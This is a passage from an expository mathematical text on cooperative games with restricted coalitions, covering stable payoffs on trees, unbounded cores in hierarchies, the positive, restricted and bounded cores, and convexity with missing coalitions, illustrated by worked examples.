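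Kaneko and Wooders had described the families geometrically, by the condition that every corner of the region of allowed weights consists of zeros and ones. A linear programming solver that maximizes the weighted total can then find a best partition. In a family that is not strongly balanced, the solver may return the pairs with weights of one half, a solution that people cannot carry out.

### A stable payoff on a tree

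The theorem says that a stable payoff exists without producing one. For trees, Demange's *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* provides a formula. Choose any player as the root and imagine the tree hanging from that player. Every other player then has exactly one neighbour above them. A player's team consists of the player and everyone below. Demange's payoff gives each player

the worth of their own team, minus the worths of the teams headed by the players directly below them.

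A player at the bottom gets what they can earn alone. Every other player gets the worth of their team minus the worths of the teams directly below them. Each team's total payoff equals its worth, because the amounts subtracted for the smaller teams are the amounts those teams receive. The root's team is N, so the payoffs add up to v(N).

To prove that no connected coalition S can block in a superadditive game, let s be the member of S closest to the root. The team of s consists of S and of some smaller teams T₁, …, Tₖ hanging below S, whose heads are just outside it. The team of s receives v(team of s) and each hanging team receives its own worth, so

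x(S) = v(team of s) − v(T₁) − … − v(Tₖ).

Each hanging team has a link to S, so adding T₁, …, Tₖ to S one at a time gives a connected coalition at every step, ending with the team of s. By superadditivity, v(S) + v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ) ≤ v(team of s). Therefore x(S) ≥ v(S).

Take the tree with the links 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 3–5 again. It has 17 connected coalitions, with these worths:

- Players 1 to 5 alone earn 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3.
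- {1,2} earns 5, {1,3} earns 4, {3,4} earns 6 and {3,5} earns 5.
- {1,2,3} earns 8, {1,3,4} earns 8, {1,3,5} earns 9 and {3,4,5} earns 10.
- {1,2,3,4} earns 12, {1,2,3,5} earns 12 and {1,3,4,5} earns 13.
- All five earn 18.

With player 1 as the root, players 2, 4 and 5 are at the bottom and get 2, 2 and 3. Player 3 heads the team {3,4,5} and gets 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. Player 1 gets 18 − 2 − 10 = 6. The pair {3,4} gets the team's 10 minus the 3 that goes to player 5. That leaves the pair with 7, and it could earn only 6 by leaving.

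A different root gives a different payoff vector, and all of them are in the core.

| Root | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Each player does best as the root, where they receive the most they can get anywhere in the core. Without the root, the rest of the tree would split into separate pieces, and every core payoff gives each piece at least its worth. The root gets all that remains after each piece receives exactly its worth.

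One way to avoid favouring anyone is to average the payoffs over all roots, as Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008) proposed in *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*. Since the core is convex, the average of core payoffs is also in the core. Herings and colleagues showed that, for graphs without cycles, this average is the only rule under which each component divides exactly its own worth and, if a link disappears, the two parts it connected lose the same amount per player.

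The example satisfies the second requirement. Without the link 1–3, {1,2} could earn 5 and {3,4,5} could earn 10, which in total is 3 less than the 18 that all five players earn together. The average solution gives 6.2 to {1,2} and 11.8 to {3,4,5}, so each group gains 0.6 per member from the link.

The better-known Myerson value requires instead that the two players at the ends of the link gain equally. On a tree it can lie outside the core even if the game is superadditive. Herings and colleagues consider n players in a line. The group of all players earns 10, as does the group of everyone except player 1. Any other connected group containing players 1 and 2 earns 8, and the remaining groups earn nothing. Adding player 1 to the rest does not raise the total, so every core payoff gives player 1 nothing and player 2 at least 8. With ten players, the Myerson value gives 3.2 to player 1 and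 about 4.3 to player 2. The average tree solution gives nothing to player 1, 8.4 to player 2, and 0.2 to each of the others.

### Games on a tree that are not superadditive

The proof for Demange's payoff uses only part of superadditivity. Removing a connected coalition from the tree leaves one or more pieces, and the proof only needs the coalition and any one of these pieces to earn at least as much together as they do separately. *The average tree solution for cooperative games with communication structure* (Herings, van der Laan and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four players in a line. Players 1 and 4 earn nothing alone, while player 2 earns 2 alone and player 3 earns 4. The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} earn 2 each, {3,4} earns 4, and both connected groups of three and the grand coalition earn 6.

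The game is not superadditive, because players 2 and 3 earn a total of 6 apart and only 2 together. It still satisfies the weaker condition for every coalition that condition covers. The condition does not apply to splitting {2,3} into {2} and {3}, because neither is a complete piece of what remains when the other leaves. All four roots give the payoff vector (0, 2, 4, 0), the only one in the core.

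If a partition is worth more than v(N), the core is empty, so no formula can give a payoff in it. This is not rare, and Demange points out that it can occur even when larger groups produce more cheaply, because a community often has to charge everyone the same price or tax even though their tastes differ. Players who are free to split up can still use the formula with p(S) in place of v(S) for each connected coalition. The function p is superadditive on the tree by construction, so the result is in the core of the partitioning game.

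Suppose the cost of running the five-player group reduces N's earnings from 18 to 14. The best partition is then {1,2} and {3,4,5}, which earns 15. With player 1 as the root, the formula gives player 1 a payoff of 15 − 2 − 10 = 3 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, so the payoff vector is (3, 2, 5, 2, 3). As always in the core of the partitioning game, each group in the best partition gets exactly what it earns, here 5 for {1,2} and 10 for {3,4,5}.

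### Hierarchies in which every game has a stable payoff

All the guarantees so far require v(N) to be at least as large as the worth of any partition. If single players cannot act alone, a family can sometimes guarantee a stable payoff without that condition. In *The bounded core for games with precedence constraints*, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2012) studied hierarchies in which a player can take part only if all their subordinates do. They call a hierarchy connected if one can get from any player to any other by moving up or down between superiors and subordinates. Every game on a connected hierarchy has a non-empty core, whatever its coalitions are worth.

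The proof shows that {N} is the only balanced collection. If i is a subordinate of j, every feasible coalition that contains j also contains i. By the property used for trees, no coalition in a balanced collection then contains i without j, so the two players belong to exactly the same coalitions in the collection. The same argument applies at each step of the hierarchy, so all players belong to the same coalitions and each of these coalitions is N.

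Payments down the hierarchy can also turn any division of v(N) into one in the core. A payment from a superior to a subordinate never reduces the total payoff of a feasible coalition, because every feasible coalition that contains the superior also contains the subordinate. Since the hierarchy is connected, any feasible coalition S other than N contains exactly one member of some pair of superior and direct subordinate. That member must be the subordinate, so S gains from the payment between them. Let M be the largest shortfall of any feasible coalition under the initial division. If every superior pays M to each direct subordinate, every feasible coalition other than N gains at least M, so all the core inequalities hold.

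Suppose a director, player 1, supervises managers 2 and 3, who both supervise a clerk, player 4. The feasible coalitions are {4}, worth 10; {2,4}, worth 5; {3,4}, worth 20; {2,3,4}, worth 0; and N, worth 4. Splitting the 4 equally gives each player 1. The largest shortfall is then 18, for {3,4}. The director therefore pays 18 to each manager, and each manager passes 18 to the clerk. The resulting payoffs, (−35, 1, 1, 37), give every feasible coalition at least its worth.

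The director ends up with a loss of 35, though, and every payoff in the core gives at least one player a loss. The pair {3,4} must receive at least 20, but the total is only 4, so players 1 and 2 must lose at least 16 between them. They accept this only because, like the subsidiary in an earlier example, they cannot leave. The guarantee is therefore strongest in organisations where it ensures the least for members who cannot leave.

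In permission structures, where players need the consent of their superiors, money has to move up instead of down, and the subordinates bear the losses. If players need the consent of every superior, a connected permission structure gives the same guarantee. If they need the consent of only one, a connected structure still does as long as one player stands above everyone else. That player then belongs to every feasible coalition, so every coalition in a balanced collection must also contain all the other players.

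If a hierarchy falls into separate parts, the members of each part still belong to the same coalitions in any balanced collection, so each part behaves like a single player. With two parts, the core is non-empty exactly when N is worth at least as much as the sum of the two parts' worths. With three parts, any two of which can act together, the parts can play the majority game, so the core can be empty even if p(N) = v(N). Removing a chain of command between departments can therefore bring back instability among departments without creating any inside them.

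### How restrictive the conditions are

Kaneko and Wooders wrote that their conditions "appear extremely restrictive". For communication graphs, one can measure this by counting trees. With four players, 16 of the 38 connected graphs are trees. With five players it is 125 of 728, and with ten players about three in a million. Adding any link to a tree also closes a cycle, so the guarantee disappears as soon as two players who used to deal through others start dealing directly.

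Two-sided markets are less fragile in this respect, because any number of new buyer-seller pairs can form without removing the guarantee. But a single pair of sellers who can earn something together is enough to create a triangle with a buyer. The guarantee can also fail in three-sided markets. If each project needs one person from each of three professions, any two of the teams {a₁,b₁,c₂}, {a₁,b₂,c₁} and {a₂,b₁,c₁} share a member, but no one belongs to all three, so Demange's test rules out a guarantee.

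The condition is restrictive mainly because it requires a stable payoff in every game. The supply chain with two distributors has a cycle, but its core is not empty. A family fails the condition if even one game on it has an empty core, and that game may have worths that would not occur in practice, such as k − 1 players on a ring earning exactly as much as all k. When the worths are known, one can apply the balancedness test directly, and the family's failure to be strongly balanced does not determine the result.

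Kaneko and Wooders also showed that when there are many players of relatively few types, and only small coalitions matter, an approximately stable payoff vector exists even if the family is not strongly balanced. For example, in a large population of identical students, at most one is left without a roommate, and compensating that student requires very little from each student.

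## Why the core can become unbounded, and the proposed repairs

As the treaty example showed, a player's payoff in the core can fall without limit when some coalitions cannot form. Whether this can happen depends only on which coalitions are feasible.

### Directions in which the core never ends

Take a payoff vector x in the core and a list y of changes, one for each player. The vectors x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and so on all stay in the core exactly when

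y(N) = 0, and y(S) ≥ 0 for every S in F.

If y(S) were negative for some feasible S, adding y to the payoffs enough times would push the total for S below its worth. If y(N) were not 0, the payoffs would no longer add up to v(N). The recession cone is the set of all lists y with y(S) ≥ 0 for every feasible S and y(N) = 0.

Finitely many linear inequalities define the core, so it can be unbounded only if it contains a half-line. A non-empty core is therefore bounded exactly when its recession cone contains only the zero vector. The conditions that define this cone do not involve the worths, so the cone is the same for all games on the same feasible family that have a non-empty core.

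Derks and Reijnierse (1998), in *Note On the core of a collection of coalitions*, showed that two properties of the feasible family determine when this is so. The first is non-degeneracy. A family is non-degenerate if we can always work out each player's payoff by adding and subtracting multiples of the feasible coalitions' total payoffs x(S).

A non-empty core has a corner exactly when the family is non-degenerate, meaning that the totals of the feasible coalitions determine every player's payoff. If they do not, some non-zero change y in the payoffs alters no feasible coalition's total. Both y and −y are then in the recession cone, so the core contains a whole line through each of its points and has no corner. If the totals do determine every payoff, no such y exists and the core contains no line. A non-empty set defined by finitely many linear inequalities has a corner if it contains no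 line, so the core has one.

The other property is that the feasible family as a whole is a balanced collection, so that every feasible coalition can have a positive weight at the same time. This holds exactly when every change in the recession cone can also be reversed. Suppose the family is balanced with weights λ(S), and y is in the cone. Then

Σ λ(S)y(S) = y(N) = 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so every y(S) is 0, and −y is in the cone too.

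Now suppose the family is not balanced. Then some feasible coalition T has weight zero in every balanced collection, because otherwise we could average balanced collections to give every feasible coalition a positive weight. Let T be worth 1 and every other feasible coalition, including N, be worth 0. Every balanced collection then has a weighted total worth of 0, so the game passes the test for a non-empty core and has a stable payoff vector y. This vector gives T at least 1, every other feasible coalition at least 0, and N exactly 0. So y is in the recession cone, but −y is not.

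If a family is both non-degenerate and balanced, any y in its cone leaves the total payoff of every feasible coalition unchanged, and the only such y is zero. A nonempty core is therefore bounded exactly when the family has both properties.

### A half-line, a line and a point

Suppose there are two players and the feasible coalitions are {1} and N. The totals x₁ and x(N) determine both payoffs, since player 2 gets x(N) − x₁. The family is not balanced. Player 2 belongs only to N, so N needs weight 1, and {1} cannot have positive weight. The core's recession cone consists of the vectors (t, −t) with t ≥ 0. If player 1 is worth 2 alone and the two together are worth 5, the core is the half-line that starts at (2, 3) and passes through (3, 2) and (10, −5).

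With three players and the feasible coalitions {1,2}, {3} and N, the properties are the other way round. The family is balanced, for example with a weight of 1/2 on each coalition, but every feasible coalition contains both player 1 and player 2 or neither. Let {1,2} be worth 4, {3} be worth 1 and N be worth 6. Player 3 then gets between 1 and 2, and the other two can split the rest in any way. The core is an unbounded strip with no corners, and it contains the line of points (t, 5 − t, 1), where t is any real number.

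In *Ensuring the boundedness of the core of games with restricted cooperation*, Grabisch (2011) treats players who always act together as one "macro-player". Merging players 1 and 2 leaves a game with a bounded core, and how the pair divides its share becomes a separate problem. Merging does not always make the core bounded. One of Grabisch's examples corresponds to four players with the feasible coalitions {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and N. No two players belong to exactly the same coalitions, so none can be merged. But raising the payoffs of players 1 and 3 by any amount and lowering those of players 2 and 4 by the same amount changes no feasible coalition's total, so the core still contains a line.

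The third case comes from Faigle's 1989 paper. All three pairs are feasible and worth 2, N is worth 3, and no player can act alone. Since players 1 and 2 must get at least 2 of the 3, player 3 gets at most 1. The same holds for the others, so the core is the single point (1, 1, 1). The family has both properties, because player 3's payoff is x(N) − x({1,2}), with similar formulas for the others, and we can give each pair a weight of 1/4 and N a weight of 1/2. The core would therefore be bounded whatever the pairs and N were worth. If N were worth 4.5, the core would be a triangle in which nobody gets more than 2.5.

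The core can therefore be bounded even if some players cannot act alone, and it is always bounded if every player can. Each player's payoff is then the total of a feasible coalition, and the family is balanced because we can give every larger coalition a tiny weight and let the single players make up the difference. This is why cores are bounded for communication graphs, ranked players, buyer–seller pairs and coalitions of limited size. In hierarchies, antimatroids and convex geometries, some players usually cannot act alone, but N can be built up through feasible coalitions by adding one player at a time. Subtracting each coalition's total from the next gives every player's payoff, so these cores have a corner if they are not empty.

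### Transfers to the players one depends on

In a hierarchy, say that player i depends on player j if every feasible coalition that contains i also contains j. If i then pays j any amount, no feasible coalition loses. Derks and Gilles proved that if the union and intersection of feasible coalitions are always feasible, every direction in the recession cone is a combination of such payments.

Their proof splits a change y in the cone into payments, one at a time. Let j be a player who gains under y, and let G be the smallest feasible coalition that contains j and has y(G) = 0. Some player in G who loses under y must depend on j. Otherwise, take the smallest feasible coalition containing each loser in G. The union of these coalitions is feasible and does not contain j. Its total under y is at least 0, and the rest of G contains j and no losers, so y(G) would be positive.

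We can therefore undo a payment from this loser to j, as large as possible while keeping y in the cone. This brings to zero either the change for one of the two players or the total of one more feasible coalition. Once these values reach zero they stay there, so after finitely many steps y is zero, and the payments we have undone add up to the original y.

Grabisch notes that Tomizawa had already proved a sharper version for strict hierarchies in 1983, in which only payments along direct links are needed. If a clerk depends on a manager and the manager on a director, a payment from the clerk to the director is the sum of a payment from the clerk to the manager and one from the manager to the director. Each direct link gives one basic direction, and a single link is enough to make the core unbounded.

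Outside hierarchies, a player may need help without needing any particular player. In the example with three board members who may act in any combination and an employee who needs the approval of any two of them, the employee cannot act alone, but the core is still bounded. Under any change in the cone, each board member must gain at least 0, and so must the group formed by the employee and the other two members. Together they make up N, whose total change is 0, so both gain exactly 0. This holds for every board member, so the employee's change is also 0.

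A player's payoff can also fall without limit when that player does not depend on any particular other player. Payments between two players therefore do not always generate the whole cone, although Grabisch's 2011 paper states that they do whenever any feasible coalition inside a larger one can grow into it one player at a time through feasible coalitions. Let the feasible coalitions be {1}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} and N = {1,2,3,4}. Player 2 needs either 1 or 3, so only player 4 depends on particular players. Suppose that players 2 and 4 each pay 1 and that players 1 and 3 each receive 1. No feasible coalition loses, so these payments can be repeated without limit and player 2's payoff can fall indefinitely. No combination of payments by player 4 alone could lower player 2's payoff.

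### Is it exploitation?

In permission structures, where players need their superiors' consent, the endless payments go from subordinates to superiors. Derks and Gilles called this "infinite exploitation" and related it to Ronald Coase's theory of the firm and Karl Marx's theory of capitalism. In their view, both theories rest on the assumption that subordinates cannot avoid exploitation by their superiors.

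A core vector in which a clerk loses a million is stable because the only people who would object cannot form a coalition without the people who benefit. The model assumes this restriction and does not explain it. Payments go from people who depend on others to the people they depend on, whatever their rank. Under the precedence rule, superiors depend on their subordinates, so a surgeon who cannot operate without a nurse could lose any amount to the nurse.

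Grabisch (2011) wants the core to be bounded because nobody can lose an unlimited amount in practice. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2013), in *On the restricted cores and the bounded core of games*, add two practical difficulties with an unbounded core. A negotiation that moves from one core vector to another may continue forever without approaching any agreement. The players also cannot choose by a lottery in which all core vectors are equally likely, because no such lottery exists on an unbounded set.

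Derks and Gilles also considered what happens if subordinates can quit and get 0. They added to the core inequalities the requirement that everyone with a superior gets at least 0. Their example is the earlier hierarchy of a director (player 1), two managers (2 and 3) and a clerk (4), in which everyone needs the consent of all superiors. The director alone earns 0, and every larger feasible coalition earns 1. The original core is unbounded and has two corners, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If subordinates can quit, only (1, 0, 0, 0) remains.

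They doubted that this result was useful, because it gives nothing to the two managers, who are the productive players. The objection is not very strong in this example, because either manager can earn the 1 with the director. Both managers therefore get nothing, like the two competing distributors in the supply chain.

### The positive core

The repairs are easiest to compare on a chain. A farmer (player 1) can earn 1 alone. A miller (player 2) can do nothing without the farmer, and together they earn 3. A baker (player 3) can do nothing without both, and all three earn 6. The feasible coalitions are {1}, {1,2} and N, and the core consists of the vectors with

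x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6.

The core's only corner is (1, 2, 3), where each player gets what they add to the total. Every other core vector is reached from there by a payment from the miller to the farmer, a payment from the baker to the miller, or both. If the miller pays 100 and the baker pays 90, the result is (101, −8, −87).

Faigle introduced the positive core, which contains the core vectors that give nobody a negative payoff. In the chain, it is a four-sided region with corners (1, 2, 3), (3, 0, 3), (6, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0). The farmer can still take everything, but the miller and the baker can no longer make a loss.

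The positive core can be empty when the core is not. Suppose bread sells so badly that all three players together earn only 2. The core still has the corner (1, 2, −1), but every core allocation gives the farmer and the miller together at least 3, so the baker loses money.

Faigle's test for the positive core differs from the test for the core in that the weights of the coalitions containing a player may sum to less than 1, so a player can be idle. The positive core is non-empty exactly when no such collection has a weighted total worth above v(N). Allowing idle players is correct here because payoffs cannot be negative, so the total payoff is at least what the other players receive. For the ordinary core it can give the wrong answer, as with the parent company and its subsidiary. In the year of the bad bread sales, {1,2} with weight 1 is worth 3, which is more than v(N) = 2, so the game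 fails the test.

Faigle also showed when the requirement leaves the core unchanged. Suppose that no feasible coalition has a negative worth, the core is not empty, and the intersection of feasible coalitions is always feasible. Then the core equals the positive core if and only if every player can act alone. If some player j cannot, the smallest feasible coalition containing j has another member, and j can transfer any amount of payoff to that member without leaving the core.

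This repair assumes that every player can quit and receive exactly 0, so it matters whether 0 is the right number. Suppose the miller pays a licence fee of 1, and we record the miller's payoff after the fee. The coalitions {1,2} and N are then worth 2 and 5, and the core moves with the fee, so (6, 0, 0) becomes (6, −1, 0). The positive core excludes this vector, which is correct if the miller could avoid the fee by closing the mill but wrong if the fee is due anyway. Grabisch and Sudhölter point out the same sensitivity in the version where only players who depend on others can quit.

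### The restricted core

Grabisch and Xie, in *The core of games on distributive lattices*, proposed a core for hierarchies that distributes the benefits level by level. The lowest level contains the players who depend on nobody, the next contains those who depend only on the lowest, and so on. The players up to each level must receive in total exactly what they earn together, so some of the core's inequalities become equalities. In the chain, this requires x₁ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 3, which leaves only (1, 2, 3).

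Grabisch (2011) asks which inequalities must become equalities to make the core bounded. An unlimited payment from i to j raises the total of every feasible coalition that contains j but not i, and changes no other feasible total. An equality x(S) = v(S) therefore stops the payment exactly when S contains j but not i. A set of equalities makes the core bounded if it stops the payment along every direct link, and the resulting core is called a restricted core.

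In the chain, one equality is not enough to bound the core. With only x₁ = 1, the baker can still pay the miller, and the vectors (1, 2 + t, 3 − t) remain for every t ≥ 0. With only x₁ + x₂ = 3, the miller can still pay the farmer. In any hierarchy, the smallest number of equalities that bounds the core is the number of links in the longest chain. A feasible coalition can separate the two ends of only one link in a chain, because it contains everyone on whom its members depend. Grabisch gives a procedure that always reaches this minimum.

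There is often more than one way to choose the equalities, and the choice affects who gets what. Add a brewer (player 4), who needs the farmer but not the miller or the baker. The feasible coalitions and their worths are:

- {1}, worth 1;
- {1,2}, worth 3;
- {1,4}, worth 2;
- {1,2,3}, worth 6;
- {1,2,4}, worth 5;
- N, worth 9.

Grabisch and Xie put the miller and the brewer on the same level, so the equalities are x₁ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 5. The baker then gets 4 and the miller and the brewer split another 4, so the restricted core is the segment from (1, 2, 4, 2) to (1, 3, 4, 1). Grabisch's procedure leaves out the brewer, on whom nobody depends, and uses x₁ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 3 instead. The miller then gets 2 and the baker and the brewer split 6, so the restricted core is the segment from (1, 2, 4, 2) to (1, 2, 3, 3). The two restricted cores have only (1, 2, 4, 2) in common.

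A restricted core can also be empty when the core is not. Suppose two millers, players 2 and 3, both need the same farmer, player 1. The farmer earns 1 alone and 4 with either miller, and all three together earn 6. Sharing by levels requires x₁ = 1. Each miller must then get at least 3, so the payoffs add up to at least 7, more than the 6 available, and no vector qualifies. But the core contains (2, 2, 2), which satisfies the other possible equalities, x₁ + x₂ = 4 and x₁ + x₃ = 4.

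Grabisch and Sudhölter's 2013 paper extends the balancedness test to this case. For each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player must now sum to one, for N, plus the number of other coalitions with equalities that contain the player. The weighted total worth of any such collection must not exceed the combined worth of N and all the other coalitions with equalities. With the equality for {1}, the farmer's weights must sum to 2 and each miller's to 1. The two pairs, each with weight 1, meet this condition and are worth a total of 8, but {1} and N are worth only 7, so the restricted core is empty.

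A restricted core suits players who have committed to sharing each stage's earnings among the people who produced them. Competition alone would not produce these equalities. In the example with two millers, the farmer can get more than 1 by making the millers compete, but the rule that players at the lowest level share exactly that level's worth forbids this.

### The bounded core

The bounded core, which Grabisch and Sudhölter introduced in 2012, does not require choosing equalities. It applies to hierarchies without mutual dependence. A core vector belongs to the bounded core if no player can take anything from someone they directly depend on without some feasible coalition falling below its worth. In the chain, (1, 2, 3) qualifies. If the miller took anything from the farmer, the farmer would have less than 1, and if the baker took anything from the miller, the farmer and the miller would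 together have less than 3. Every other core vector includes a payment, from miller to farmer or from baker to miller, that could grow without limit within the core, and the payer could take part of it back.

The bounded core is the union of all restricted cores. If no further transfer is possible along any link, then for each link some coalition that contains the recipient of the endless payment, but not the payer, gets exactly its worth. These coalitions give the equalities that define a restricted core. The bounded core is nonempty whenever the core is, because it contains every corner of the core. In the table below, the restricted core uses Grabisch and Xie's levels.

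| Game | Positive core | Restricted core | Bounded core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, v(N) = 6 | Region with corners (1, 2, 3), (3, 0, 3), (6, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Chain, v(N) = 2 | Empty | (1, 2, −1) | (1, 2, −1) |
| Two millers, v(N) = 6 | Region with corners (2, 2, 2), (4, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0), (6, 0, 0) | Empty | (2, 2, 2) |
| Two millers, v(N) = 8 | Region with corners (1, 3, 4), (1, 4, 3), (4, 0, 4), (4, 4, 0), (8, 0, 0) | From (1, 3, 4) to (1, 4, 3) | From (1, 3, 4) to (1, 4, 3) |

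The second row shows that the bounded core does not protect players from losses. It caps the baker's loss at 1, but a baker who could close the bakery would still do so.

With the two millers, the bounded core moves from one restricted core to the other as v(N) rises. Below 7 the farmer gets more than 1, at 7 both sets of equalities give (1, 3, 3), and above 7 the farmer gets exactly 1 and the millers can split the rest in a range of ways. The bounded core does not jump at 7, and Grabisch and Sudhölter proved that it always changes continuously with the worths.

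Unlike the core, the bounded core need not be convex. In the game with the brewer, it consists of two line segments that meet at (1, 2, 4, 2), one from each choice of equalities. The midpoint between their far ends, (1, 2.5, 3.5, 2), is in the core but not in the bounded core, because the baker could take 0.5 from the miller. Negotiators who propose two acceptable divisions therefore cannot always settle by splitting the difference. Adding all averages of the corners of the core would fill the gap, but some players could then still take more from those they depend on.

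Grabisch and Sudhölter also characterised the bounded core by a list of properties, much as Peleg did for the ordinary core. The condition that the set of selected vectors is always bounded distinguishes it from the full core. Suppose a two-player game has feasible coalitions {1} and N, both worth 0. Doubling the worths leaves this game unchanged. If a rule's selected payoffs must double when the worths double, then whenever it selects x it also selects 2x, 4x and so on. A bounded rule can therefore select only (0, 0), although the core contains every vector (t, −t) with t ≥ 0. For hierarchies in which all players are connected, the result extends to any number of players through properties that apply when some players take their payoffs and leave.

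Grabisch and Sudhölter interpret the bounded core as the outcome when every boss takes as much as possible from their direct subordinates. This fits the precedence rule, where bosses depend on subordinates. But the feasible coalitions {1}, {1,2} and N also describe a director, a manager and a clerk who each need the consent of those above them. The bounded core is still (1, 2, 3), but now the director gets only what they earn alone, while the manager and the clerk take as much as they can from their superiors. If the director has the stronger bargaining position, one would expect (6, 0, 0), at the other end of the positive core.

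## Convex games and marginal payoffs with missing coalitions

In the chain of farmer, miller and baker, the core's only corner pays each player what they add to the total when they join. When every coalition can form, all corners of a convex game's core are of this kind. This result does not hold in general when some coalitions cannot form, and how much of it still holds depends on which coalitions are feasible.

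### Convex games when every coalition can form

A game on all coalitions is convex when the union of any two coalitions and the group of their common members earn at least as much in total as the two coalitions themselves:

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Here S and T stand for the two coalitions, S ∪ T for their union and S ∩ T for their common members. Equivalently, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The game of the three delivery firms is not convex, because firm 3 adds 300 to firm 1 but only 200 to firms 1 and 2. It would be convex if all three firms together saved 700 instead of 600.

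A marginal vector pays each player what they add when the players join one at a time.

| Order of joining | v(N) = 600 | v(N) = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 400, 200) | (0, 400, 300) |
| 1, 3, 2 | (0, 300, 300) | (0, 400, 300) |
| 2, 1, 3 | (400, 0, 200) | (400, 0, 300) |
| 2, 3, 1 | (400, 0, 200) | (500, 0, 200) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (300, 300, 0) | (300, 400, 0) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (400, 200, 0) | (500, 200, 0) |

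With 700 to share, these vectors are the five corners of the core. With 600, the first two are not in the core, because firms 1 and 3 would block (0, 400, 200) and firms 1 and 2 would block (0, 300, 300).

Shapley described the cores of convex games in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), and the version published in 1971 became the standard reference. The corners of a convex game's core are exactly the game's marginal vectors. Ichiishi proved in 1981 that a game is convex if all its marginal vectors are in the core. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors over all orders of the players, so in a convex game it is also in the core.

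The lecture notes *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) give a short proof that, in a convex game, the marginal payoff vector x for any order of joining is a corner of the core. Take any coalition S. When a member of S arrives, the players already present include all the members of S who came earlier. By convexity, the newcomer adds at least as much to everyone present as to those earlier members alone. Summing over the members of S gives x(S) ≥ v(S), so x is in the core. It is a corner because, for every k from 1 to n, the first k arrivals together get exactly their worth, and these n equations determine every payoff.

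The Weber set is the set of all weighted averages of marginal vectors. When every coalition can form, it contains the core even if the game is not convex. In the game with 600 to share, the corner (100, 300, 200) of the core is not a marginal vector, but it is three quarters of (0, 400, 200) plus one quarter of (400, 0, 200).

### Missing orders and missing worths

If some coalitions cannot form, players cannot join in every order. On the line 1–2–3, if player 1 joins first, player 3 cannot join second. Ten players on a line can join in only 512 of the 3,628,800 orders, since each newcomer must attach to one end of the group. In the housing market with two sellers and two buyers, the players cannot form N by joining one at a time, because no coalition of three is feasible.

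When several players join at once, Grabisch describes giving the whole increase in worth to one of them. In the earlier game, {1,2} is worth 4, {3} is worth 1 and N is worth 6. If players 1 and 2 join first, the result is (4, 0, 2) or (0, 4, 2). If player 3 joins first, it is (5, 0, 1) or (0, 5, 1). All four vectors are in the core, but none is a corner, because this core has no corners.

Missing coalitions also cause a problem for the definition of convexity. In the housing market, the union of {A,C} and {A,D} has no defined worth, so the inequality cannot be applied to them. Several game theorists have therefore required the inequality only for some pairs of coalitions.

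### Convexity for overlapping coalitions only

Faigle studied families in which any two overlapping feasible coalitions have a feasible union and a feasible intersection, as on a tree. His definition of convexity requires the convexity inequality only for coalitions that overlap. This weaker condition does not guarantee a stable payoff. For example, suppose two players are worth 1 each alone and 1 together. The condition holds trivially because whenever two feasible coalitions overlap, one contains the other, but the core is empty.

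Under this condition, only partitions need checking, because the core is non-empty exactly when no partition of N into feasible coalitions is worth more than v(N). To see why, take any list of feasible coalitions that includes every player m times, as in Faigle's version of the general test. Whenever two coalitions on the list overlap and neither contains the other, replace them with their union and intersection. Every player still appears m times, and by convexity the total worth does not fall. Each replacement makes the sizes more unequal, so the process must stop, and any two coalitions left are then either disjoint or nested. The coalitions not contained in any larger one, taken once each, form a partition of N. Removing it leaves a list that includes every player m − 1 times, and repeating the step splits the whole list into m partitions. If none is worth more than v(N), the original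 list is worth at most m·v(N), so the game passes the test.

Grabisch's survey states this theorem with a weaker condition, which exempts overlapping coalitions whose union is N. The theorem is false in that form. With three players, the union of any two different pairs is N, so the majority game would count as convex. No partition of N is worth more than 1, yet the game's core is empty.

### When all marginal vectors are in the core

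In a convex geometry, intersections of feasible coalitions are feasible, and any feasible coalition can be enlarged one player at a time, staying feasible, until it includes every player. Bilbao, Lebrón and Jiménez (1999), in *The core of games on convex geometries*, called a game on a convex geometry quasi-convex if the convexity inequality holds for all feasible S and T whose union is feasible. Such a game is quasi-convex exactly when all its marginal vectors are in the core.

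Oyama's argument still works in one direction. Suppose a player i in S joins a group B, and let A be the set of members of S already in B. Both A and A ∪ {i} are feasible because each is the intersection of S with a feasible group. Applying the inequality to B and A ∪ {i} shows that i adds at least as much to B as to A.

For the converse, suppose all marginal vectors are in the core and S ∪ T is feasible. Let the common members of S and T join first, then the rest of T, then the rest of S, then everyone else. In the resulting vector x, the coalitions S ∩ T, T and S ∪ T get exactly their worths, so

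x(S) = v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) − v(T).

Since x is in the core, x(S) ≥ v(S), which is the required inequality.

On a tree, a game can have a stable payoff without being quasi-convex. Talman and Yamamoto's game on the line 1–2–3 has a stable payoff, but it is not quasi-convex because the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} are worth 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 1.7, while N and {2} are together worth 1. If the players join in the order 2, 1, 3, the marginal vector is (0.8, 0, 0.2), and players 2 and 3 block it. Okamoto (2003), in *Some properties of the core on convex geometries*, showed that the core of a quasi-convex game is a stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, as Shapley had shown for convex games on all coalitions.

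### Convex games on hierarchies

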